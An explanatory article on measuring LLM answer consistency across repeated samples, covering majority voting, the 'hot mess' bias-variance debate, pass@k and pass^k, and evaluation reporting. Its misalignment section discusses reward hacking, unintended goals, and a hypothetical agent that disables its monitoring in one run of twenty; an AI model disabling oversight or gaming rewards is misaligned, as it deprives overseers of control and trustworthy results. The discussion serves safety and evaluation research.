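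The accuracy of a vote on a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling and find that votes settle near it within a few dozen samples. The share of questions with at least one right sample keeps rising after that, so there are more and more questions where the model produces a right answer but the vote doesn't select it. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, the right answer appeared at least once but wasn't selected by the vote on 6.6% of problems.

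### Not knowing the answer, and questions without a single answer

The variable part shows how much the answers vary, but not why. Researchers distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the question or task itself. Nahum and colleagues give "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an aleatoric case because it doesn't name a sport. A clear question about an obscure fact is an epistemic case.

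If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user means or decline to answer. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should express doubt or look the answer up, or its developers should improve it. Taking a vote among the sampled answers applies neither remedy. On an ambiguous question, the vote picks whichever reading the model answers more often, which may not be the one the user meant.

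Some methods try to separate the two by comparing entropies. The tester samples answers to a clarified version of the question for each reading, then calculates

ambiguity = H(all answers together) − average H(answers to one reading)

Suppose a model's answers to the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* split evenly between the two actors. The overall entropy is then 1 bit, whether the model can match each actor to the right film or is guessing between the two names. If it can match them, the entropy within each reading of the question is 0, so ambiguity accounts for the full bit. If it is guessing, the entropy within each reading is also 1 bit, so ambiguity accounts for none of it.

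Gaps in the model's knowledge can distort this result, an effect Nahum and colleagues call epistemic leakage. If a model knows only the 2016 film, for example, the measured ambiguity would be 0.

A lack of knowledge doesn't always produce varied answers either. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a model that doesn't know an answer tends to spread its probability more evenly over the options. That tendency has large exceptions. When Bradley tested GPT-4o without the reading passages, it kept choosing the same wrong option. Missing knowledge therefore adds to the variable part of the error if the model guesses differently each time, and to the systematic part if it always makes the same guess.

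### When voting makes most questions worse

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a hard benchmark of 198 questions. Two small models without built-in reasoning answered each question 64 times at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a majority vote over 64 samples.

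| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains can be larger than the losses. When the most common answer is wrong, the solve rate is below 50%, so voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 points. When the most common answer to a four-option question is right, the solve rate can be just over 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points.

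The share of questions on which voting lowered accuracy is nearly the same as the share with a wrong modal answer. Qwen's vote accuracy of 36.9% means that its modal answer was wrong on about 125 questions, and voting lowered accuracy on 112 of them. On most of the rest, the right answer probably never appeared, so voting could not lower accuracy. The count also includes very small losses. If a model gives the right answer once in 64 samples, voting reduces its accuracy on that question from 1.6% to 0, and the question counts as worse.

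These models' errors were more variable than systematic, but voting barely reduced them. Bahuguna reports how many questions fell into each of three ranges of agreement, and the midpoints of those ranges give Qwen an average agreement of about 0.63. On that estimate, about 0.29 of its 0.66 error was systematic and about 0.37 was variable. A vote over 64 samples reduced the error only to 0.63, because most of the answers that differed from the modal answer were on questions where the modal answer was wrong.

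Ideally, a system would vote only where voting helps. If the best number of votes for each question were known, Qwen's accuracy would reach 48.6% and Llama's 44.0%, though Bahuguna estimates that these figures are a few points too high because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna tried to get close to these figures without the answer key by drawing eight samples first. If at least 75% of them agreed, the system returned their answer, and otherwise it voted over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as voting every time.

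Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed as a signal, but the design of this rule makes a gain unlikely. An answer that wins at least six of eight samples is nearly always the one a vote over 64 would return, so the rule saves samples but rarely changes the answer. High agreement was also a poor sign of a right answer in this data. When at least three-quarters of Llama's samples agreed, the most common answer was right on 28.6% of questions, compared with 30.4% when fewer than half agreed. Only 35 questions had such high agreement, so the small difference may be due to chance.

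The high share of questions on which voting lowered accuracy is specific to weak models on hard questions. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting can lower accuracy only on questions with a solve rate below one half, and a strong model can have few of these. GPT-6 Astra has an average error of 3.7% on the same benchmark, so its error can exceed one half on at most 7.4% of the questions.

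### Samples that disagree are still confident

If samples disagreed with the modal answer because the model was uncertain which option letter to write when it answered, a tester could spot this in the token probabilities. Bahuguna compared the probability of the letter Qwen wrote with that of the next most likely letter. In samples that disagreed with the modal answer, the median ratio was at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna had fixed this prediction in advance and tested it on 69 questions not yet analysed.

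Bahuguna concludes that the disagreeing samples are as committed to their answers as the ones that agree. The figures support this fairly well. At least 75.5% of the disagreeing samples had a ratio above about 22,000 to one, compared with about 78% of all measured samples on the full benchmark.

The ratio does contain some information about correctness. Across the whole benchmark, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones were above the same threshold. But when Bahuguna compared correct and wrong samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 2.2). The ratio can therefore help a little in identifying which questions the model gets right, but it doesn't help choose between two samples that disagree.

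A likely explanation is that the model's answer is set earlier in the text, as with the tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found to switch the final answer. The reasoning before the letter then leaves little doubt about which letter follows. Bahuguna measured only the letter, so the data fit this explanation but don't show where the choice occurred.

Averaging uncertainty over the whole response works no better, because the answer is only one token in a response that averaged 602. The average entropy per token was 0.2232 with the answer included and 0.2237 without it (in natural-logarithm units), so it measures almost only how predictable the prose is. A tester therefore has to sample more than one response to find out whether the model would give the same answer again.

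### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to divide the error of repeated predictions:

error = bias² + variance

If the true value is 10 and two predictions are 12 and 14, the mean prediction is 13. The squared bias is (13 − 10)² = 9, the variance around the mean is 1, and the average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to language models to study how they fail. They wanted to know whether the failures of very capable models would look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of inconsistent actions. Traditionally, the variance comes from training a model several times. Here it comes from running the same trained model repeatedly. For a set of questions, they define

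error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model always makes the same errors, and a value of 1 means all the error comes from variation.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on GPQA, MMLU, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they took three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes the effect of changing the prompt.

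Option letters can't be averaged, so multiple-choice questions need a different formula. The main one in the paper uses the logarithm of the probability that each sample gives to the right option. A single-letter sample gives that option a probability of 1 and the others 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the researchers replace 0 with about 10⁻¹². Each wrong sample then has a loss of −ln(10⁻¹²) ≈ 27.6, and each right one has a loss of almost 0.

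In an appendix to their own study of contradictions, Graham and colleagues worked out what this formula amounts to:

error ≈ 27.6 × (1 − s)

bias² ≈ 27.6 × (a − s)

variance ≈ 27.6 × (1 − a)

These are the same two parts as in the voting calculation, multiplied by a constant. Error-incoherence on one question is therefore about (1 − a)/(1 − s), the variable part's share of the error. The approximation applies to the open models, which answered with a letter. In the paper's main results, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models instead gave a probability for each option, though Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns when those models answered with letters.

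### Results for longer reasoning and larger models

In all their main comparisons, Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on questions where the model's reasoning was longer on average. On programming tasks, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions.

Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared samples of the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning.

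The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. For Qwen3, error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy groups and tended to rise on the hardest group, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 had a similar rise on the hardest group, but Llama 3 did not. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on the other four groups, and considers the upward slopes for Qwen3 to be noise.

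Two other comparisons in the paper link capability with incoherence. In the first, very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. In the second, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

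Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as expected, and the bias stayed the same. Voting can increase the bias, since it moves the error towards 1 on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

### A model that is nearly always right can score as fully incoherent

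Graham and colleagues object that error-incoherence gives results that contradict the ordinary meaning of the word. They ran the original code on made-up tallies of nine answers to a three-option question:

| Tally | Answers that depart from the modal one | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1 of 9 | 1.000 |
| 1 right, 8 make the same mistake | 1 of 9 | 0.125 |
| 4 right, 3 make one mistake, 2 another | 5 of 9 | 0.997 |
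| 3 right, 3 make one mistake, 3 another | 6 of 9 | 0.940 |

Two models that depart from their most common answer equally often can get very different scores. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, while one that repeats the same mistake eight times out of nine scores close to the minimum. When the most common answer is right, the systematic part of the error is 0, so the variable part is the entire error, however small.

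The effect carries over to a whole benchmark, where error-incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the modal answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 90% of the time on 50 of 100 questions and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 50. Across all samples, 5% differ from the modal answer and 55% are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0.09. A stronger model is right 95% of the time on 90 questions and always makes the same mistake on the other 10. For this model, 4.5% of samples differ from the modal answer and 14.5% are wrong, which gives 0.31. The stronger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high.

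To check whether this happens in practice, Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3:

- the entropy of the answers
- the chance that two samples of the same question differ
- the share of samples that depart from the modal answer
- the share of wrong samples on questions that the model usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on the full GPQA set and on its hardest fifth. The first three measures don't use the answer key, so higher accuracy can't raise them just by reducing the total error.

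### Do other formulas answer the objection?

Hägele and colleagues can reply that their results don't depend on one formula. They repeated the analysis with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives and the right ones, and found similar patterns. They also used a simple right-or-wrong score, but only to measure bias and variance separately, because that score doesn't yield a valid ratio over many questions.

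This reply shows that the patterns aren't caused by the logarithm or the constant 27.6, but the Brier version has the same problem. When each sample is a single letter and pᵢ is the share of samples that choose option i, its error is 2(1 − s) and its variance is 1 − Σpᵢ². Error-incoherence is then

(1 − Σpᵢ²) / (2(1 − s))

If the model gives only the right answer and one wrong answer, this simplifies to s, the solve rate. The first two tallies in the table would score 0.89 and 0.11 instead of 1.000 and 0.125. On such questions, a model automatically becomes more "incoherent" as it becomes more accurate. The objection therefore applies to both formulas, and their agreement doesn't resolve it.

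### Model size

The objection is a serious problem for the claim that larger models are sometimes more incoherent. On the hardest questions, the larger models changed their answers less often than the smaller ones. Their error-incoherence could still rise because their systematic errors fell even faster.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, had already stressed in a reply to RobertM that the measure describes the composition of the errors, not their number. On that reading, the results for size aren't wrong. A score of 1.000 for eight right answers and one wrong one correctly indicates that a vote would remove all the error. But the results don't show whether the model as a whole behaves less consistently.

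Sohl-Dickstein also argues that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey and the experiment with very small models. Graham and colleagues' re-measurement covers neither, but both are weak evidence about large language models. The survey records people's impressions, and RobertM argues that the smallest models in the experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, so their errors don't resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal.

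Even the mix of errors doesn't always change in the same direction as models grow. Tan and colleagues found that repeated mistakes made up a growing share of errors in larger models, the opposite of a rise in error-incoherence. Their questions covered general knowledge and basic science, so this fits the fall in error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found on easier questions. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence inconsistent, which describes the evidence fairly.

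### Reasoning length

The same objection doesn't explain why error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. Questions with longer reasoning had lower accuracy, which by Graham and colleagues' argument should reduce error-incoherence. If the error and the variable part's share of it both increase, the variable part must grow faster than the error. For example, if the error doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 and error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the share of samples that differ from the most common answer must rise from 0.10 to 0.24.

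The comparison within questions also avoids the problem. Accuracy was about the same for the shorter and longer samples, so a change in accuracy can't account for much of the difference. For the safety questions with open answers, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the answers were. This method uses neither an answer key nor a ratio, and on most of the question sets the spread still increased with the length of the reasoning.

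It is less clear that longer reasoning causes the variation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. The link between reasoning length and variation could then come from the questions rather than from how the models reason. A model may also reason longer on runs where it is already undecided.

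The experiment with reasoning budgets is evidence that longer reasoning doesn't by itself make errors more variable. When Hägele and colleagues used the providers' settings to let models reason for longer, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. In Althoubi's comparison, wrong answers also matched each other more often when reasoning was turned on. So although unusually long reasoning on a question is a useful warning that the answer may change on another run, limiting its length wouldn't necessarily make the answers more stable.

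### From inconsistent errors to misalignment

Hägele and colleagues use the results to predict how more capable AI systems will fail. They compare bias to a system that consistently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, and variance to an industrial accident. In one of their examples, an AI has the goal of running a nuclear power plant but turns to French poetry instead. They expect future failures to look more like accidents because errors became more variable on longer tasks.

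They don't conclude that such systems would be safe. A model can learn a badly chosen training objective very well. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers wanted. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias may shrink while the second kind remains. They therefore argue for more research on faulty training objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

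RobertM argues in a post that low bias relative to variance is little evidence about whether a powerful system would pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that low relative bias would be a better position to be in, because any unintended goal would probably differ between runs and over time. Another of the paper's authors agrees in the comments on the post that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

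The weakest step is inferring goals from wrong answers. A repeated mistake on a science exam usually comes from something like a shortcut or a misconception, which doesn't require an unintended goal. Variation on questions about a model's own wishes is also hard to interpret, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. In Hägele and colleagues' example of high variation, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options from one sample to the next when asked about being disconnected.

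The formula can also classify consistent misbehaviour as pure variance. Suppose that, over thousands of runs, an agent does its task properly in 19 of every 20 and disables its monitoring in the other one, always in exactly the same way. The modal behaviour is correct, so the systematic part is 0 and error-incoherence is 1, the score for an accident-prone system. The collision index, which compares only the failures with each other, would also be 1, but on that index a 1 means that every failure is the same. To find out whether rare failures share a pattern, a tester therefore has to collect enough of them to compare, and can't infer it from how often the model departs from its usual behaviour.

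## Reporting the breakdown in a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and testers usually report the result as one percentage per benchmark. With repeated samples, they can also report how many questions fall into each category, or summary figures calculated from the same counts.

### Four figures from the same samples

Four summary figures are in common use:

- *Average accuracy* is the mean solve rate over all questions.
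- *Majority-vote accuracy* is the share of questions on which a majority vote is right. With unlimited samples, it is the share of questions whose modal answer is right.
- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. On a question with solve rate s, it equals 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.
- *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k samples are right, which is sᵏ.

The tester averages pass@k and pass^k over the questions. With k = 1, both equal average accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of questions that the model ever gets right, and pass^k falls towards the share that it always gets right.

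Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is always right on 60 of them and always makes the same mistake on 15. On the other 25, its answers split between the right answer and a single rival. The table shows how many questions each group adds to each figure:

| Questions | Solve rate | Average | Unlimited vote | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 60% | 9 | 15 | 15.0 | 0.1 |
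| 10 | 40% | 4 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 73 | 75 | 84.9 | 60.1 |

A second model answers every question correctly 73% of the time. Its average score is also 73, but it scores 100 under voting with unlimited samples, almost exactly 100 on pass@10, and only 4.3 on pass^10 (0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.043).

Three of the four figures depend only on the solve rates, but the vote also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the wrong answers on the ten 40% questions were spread evenly over six alternatives, each alternative would have a 10% share and the right answer would be the most common. The first model's vote would then score 85 instead of 75, and its other three figures would stay the same.

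The choice of k matters too, so a score labelled only "pass@k" or "pass^k" is hard to interpret:

| k | pass@k, first model | pass@k, second model | pass^k, first model | pass^k, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 79.0 | 92.7 | 67.0 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 61.3 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 60.1 | 4.3 |

### Does a dangerous capability exist?

Suppose the 100 questions are hacking tasks, and the tester wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. An attacker can try many times and needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant figure. By that measure, the second model is more worrying because it would almost certainly solve any of the 100 tasks within ten attempts, while the first model never solves 15 of them.

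The right k is the number of attempts an attacker could make, which may be far more than the tester drew. If all 50 samples on a task fail, the true solve rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

pass@k also assumes that the attacker can recognise the attempt that worked. That is easy for a program that breaks into a system, since it either gets in or doesn't. Someone who has ten conflicting answers to a chemistry question may have no way to pick the right one, and for that person the average or the majority vote is closer to the real benefit.

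On multiple-choice questions, a high pass@k may come from guessing alone. Random guesses among four options would score 94% on pass@10. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) avoids this problem because FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which a model would rarely guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Across every model's runs that Epoch AI had on file, 57% of the problems were solved at least once.

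Epoch AI recommends the 29% figure for people who want to use the model on such problems, and treats the 57% figure as a sign of what later models might soon solve reliably. Each doubling of the number of GPT-5 runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 points for the second run to 1.5 points for the last sixteen. To check whether many more problems were within reach, Epoch AI drew 100 further samples on each of ten unsolved problems, and none was correct. Some of the unsolved problems may have had wrong answer keys. The estimate allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but Epoch AI's 2026 revision addressed errors in 42%.

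### Can people rely on the system?

The relevant figure for reliability is pass^k. The first model can do 60 of the 100 tasks every time, so a company could safely hand those tasks over if it found out which they were. The second model can't do any of the tasks reliably, since it is likely to fail at least once in ten attempts at each one.

Researchers at Princeton University make this argument in the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to US guidance on benchmark testing. They point out that developers can work on a fixed set of failures, but failures that occur on different tasks in each run are much harder to plan for.

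The metric pass^k describes repeats of the same task, so a pass^10 of 60 doesn't mean that the first model has a 60% chance of getting through a day's work of ten tasks. If someone draws ten tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, each model has about a 4% chance (0.73¹⁰) of getting all ten right. The first model is therefore more useful only to people who know which tasks to give it.

pass^k is also a harsh measure, since one failure in k counts as much as k failures. Scorio's *API Reference*, the manual for a package of evaluation formulas, describes a softer version that requires only a chosen share of the k samples to be right. If the tester requires at least 8 of 10, the first model scores 62.6 and the second 46.6, so the second model looks far better than its pass^10 of 4.3 suggests.

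*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, outcome consistency, for AI agents (models that act through software tools). It is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. The first model in the example scores 0.76 and the second 0.21. A model that failed every task would score 1, so the score can be interpreted only alongside accuracy.

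A small number of runs inflates outcome consistency. With K runs per task, the expected value is too high by 4s(1 − s)/K. The Princeton team uses five runs, which would give the second model a score of about 0.37 instead of 0.21. The team tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability, which combines consistency with several other measures, had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

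### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If c of n samples on a question are right, a tester could simply use c/n in place of the true solve rate. For k above 1, this overstates pass^k and understates pass@k on average, because the formulas are curved and chance errors in c/n don't cancel out. The standard remedy is to look at every group of k samples that could be picked from the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

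pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

NVIDIA's evaluation software uses the first formula, and Scorio uses the second. In Scorio's example, a model answers two questions five times each, getting the first right 3 times and the second right 4 times. The five answers to each question form ten pairs. Both answers are right in 3 of the pairs for the first question and 6 for the second, so pass^2 is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. Squaring the observed solve rates would give (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.50.

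The formulas need at least k samples per question. When there are fewer, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate pass^k by fitting a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, an extension of the beta-binomial model, to the solve rates. They tested this on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, using five of the 80 samples per question to predict results for k = 60. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the simple method. On maths competitions with 30 to 53 problems, it was 4.8 to 6.6 points.

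On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the 95% intervals contained the 80-sample result for all 20 models, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the counting formulas whenever there are at least k samples. When samples are few, pass@k is also a poor way to rank models. *Don't Pass@k* found that its own Bayesian averages gave stable rankings with far fewer samples on maths competition problems.

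### What laboratories and evaluators publish

Many evaluators already collect repeated samples, but most of the published results are averages.

Developers publish test results for a new model in a system card. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports most coding scores as averages over five trials at default sampling settings. Anthropic took rival models' scores from their developers' cards without rerunning the tests. *Section 6*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also gives averages over five trials.

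Mythos Preview averaged 94.5% on GPQA Diamond over five trials of 198 questions, so about 54 of its 990 answers were wrong. If the model missed the same 11 questions nearly every time, its pass^5 would be about 94%. If it missed 54 different questions once each, its pass^5 would be about 73%. Both cases give the same average, but the per-question results from five trials are enough to tell them apart.

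Liquid AI's Pipette dashboard has the same gap. It collects five answers to each GPQA Diamond question and publishes the share of all 990 answers that are correct. This figure, labeled pass@1, is the average accuracy.

Default settings in evaluation software encourage the habit. The *scoring and metrics* page for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program, lists "take_first" as the default for repeated samples. A tester who draws ten samples per question and keeps this default gets a score based only on the first sample.

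Inspect, the free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers more ways to combine repeats, which are called epochs in Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the default is the mean, and the other options include pass@k, pass^k, and "at_least_k", which counts a question as passed if at least k samples are right. With ten epochs, "at_least_8" would count the questions with a solve rate of 80% or more.

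Inspect's "mode" option returns the most common *score* after the scorer has marked each answer right or wrong, so it can differ from a majority vote on the answers. If 40% of the samples are right and the wrong ones are split evenly among six answers, a vote would pick the right answer, but the most common score would be "incorrect". Inspect also has a frequency count, but it pools all the questions. To get the breakdown, a tester has to tally the individual answers in the logs for each question.

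Epoch AI gives outsiders the most data for building the breakdown themselves. In its own benchmark tests, it runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, publishes the mean with a margin of one standard error, and lets visitors open the log of each run. A reader could build the full breakdown for a model by going through its 16 answers to each of the 198 questions, or 3,168 answers in total. Logs for one of its maths benchmarks are unavailable for copyright reasons, and those for FrontierMath cover only ten public problems.

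Official guidance has moved towards repeated samples. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of practices for benchmark testing, for comment (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further by making several runs per task a basic requirement and asking for the variance across runs on each task.

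*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is joint guidance from government institutes in ten jurisdictions. It tells evaluators to run several trials per question and document how they combined the results, because a mean, a majority vote and pass@k measure different things. It also asks them to keep complete logs, though they can do this without publishing tallies.

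A second NIST report, NIST AI 800-3, comes close to a breakdown by pattern. It uses a statistical model to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question (NIST, *New Report*, 2026). The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from question to question. The two sets therefore differ in the same way as the two models in the example, though less sharply.

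### Refusals, unreadable answers and failed grading

The tester also has to decide how to handle samples that contain no usable answer. For example, Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety measure, and when Vals AI tested it, Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives the GPQA Diamond score as 93.18% with these replacements and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. In the higher score, Opus 4.8 supplied the correct answers to about 75 of the 198 questions.

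Which score is better depends on the purpose. A reliability figure should count a refusal as a failure, because the user gets no answer. But a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, so counting it as one could hide a dangerous capability that reappears when someone gets around the safeguards.

Unreadable answers can lower a score below chance. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%.

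A failure of the grading program is different because it has nothing to do with the tested model. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four questions: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one grade that the software couldn't read. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 0.5. With repeated samples, a question with one right answer and one unreadable grade gets an average of 1.0 by default, and the summary lists no missing scores. The default also turns refusals and empty answers into zeros, so a tester who wants to count them separately has to do so before averaging.

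### Intervals that resample questions

A tester who draws 50 samples on each of 100 questions has 5,000 answers, but they aren't 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about the model's ability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore computes the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from one mean score per question. With N questions and K samples each,

standard error² = (V + W/K) / N

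where V is the variance of the true solve rates across questions and W is the average of s(1 − s), the variance within a question. For the first model V is 0.137 and W is 0.060. For the second V is 0 and W is 0.197. This gives the following standard errors for the average score, in percentage points:

| Method, with 50 samples on each of 100 questions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 5,000 answers as independent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
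| Use one solve rate per question | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Count only the variation within these 100 questions | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Pooling the answers understates the first model's standard error by a factor of six if the tester wants to generalise to other questions of the same kind, but overstates it if the tester cares only about these 100 questions. NIST calls these two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on one but not the other. Such errors seem to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

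For the category counts, the tester can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the samples of each drawn question together.
3. Count the questions in each category.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the counts.

For the first model's 60 consistently correct questions, the range is about 50 to 70. Sampling each question more times would make its category more certain but would hardly narrow the range, because the tester would still have only 100 questions.

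The bootstrap fails for an empty category. If no question is consistently wrong, no redrawn set will contain one, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 0 to 4 out of 100. UK AISI recommends it for right-or-wrong scores in general because it stays accurate when samples are small or scores are near 0% or 100%.

When questions come in groups, such as several paraphrases of one question or several questions about one text, the tester should resample whole groups. Miller found that this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test in which 9,622 questions share 588 passages.

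### More samples or more questions?

With a fixed budget, taking more samples per question usually means using fewer questions. If new questions are free to obtain, adding them improves the estimate of one model's average score more than resampling the same questions does. For example, suppose solve rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A thousand answers then give a standard error of 1.6 points if they come from 1,000 questions, and 3.2 points if they come from 100 questions sampled ten times each.

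Good questions do cost something, though. If writing and checking one costs c times as much as drawing one sample, the standard error for a given budget is smallest at

K = √(c × W/V)

Assuming solve rates are evenly spread, a question that costs as much as 50 samples should get √(50 × 2) = 10 samples. On an existing benchmark, new questions may be unavailable. Miller calculates that, under the same assumption, taking K samples per question can then reduce the variance of the average only to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-sample value. Two samples remove a third of the variance, six remove 56%, and no number of samples can remove more than two thirds.

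Lowering the temperature can steady the score, but it would remove most of the variation that a breakdown by answer pattern is meant to measure. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend temperature 0 (greedy decoding) with a fixed random seed, because fewer repeats are then enough for a stable score on the same questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature. If true-or-false questions have solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. The variance across questions then rises from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single random sample, but repeats can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the score itself; Blackwell and colleagues found that it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one test from 0.55 to 0.59.

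Repeated samples help more when the tester is comparing two models on the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the tester compares only average scores, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many samples lowers it to between 2 and 4.

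Placing a question in a category can take from 20 to several hundred samples, depending on the cut-off, but a tester doesn't have to draw that many on every question. With 1,000 questions, two samples on each would give a good average, and another 48 on a random 100 would give the category shares. This takes 6,800 answers instead of the 50,000 needed to sample every question 50 times, but the shares are less precise. If 15% of the questions are consistently wrong, the 95% interval is about 9% to 23% with 100 questions and 13% to 17% with 1,000. The 100 questions have to be chosen at random, because picking those where the first two samples disagree would overrepresent unstable questions.

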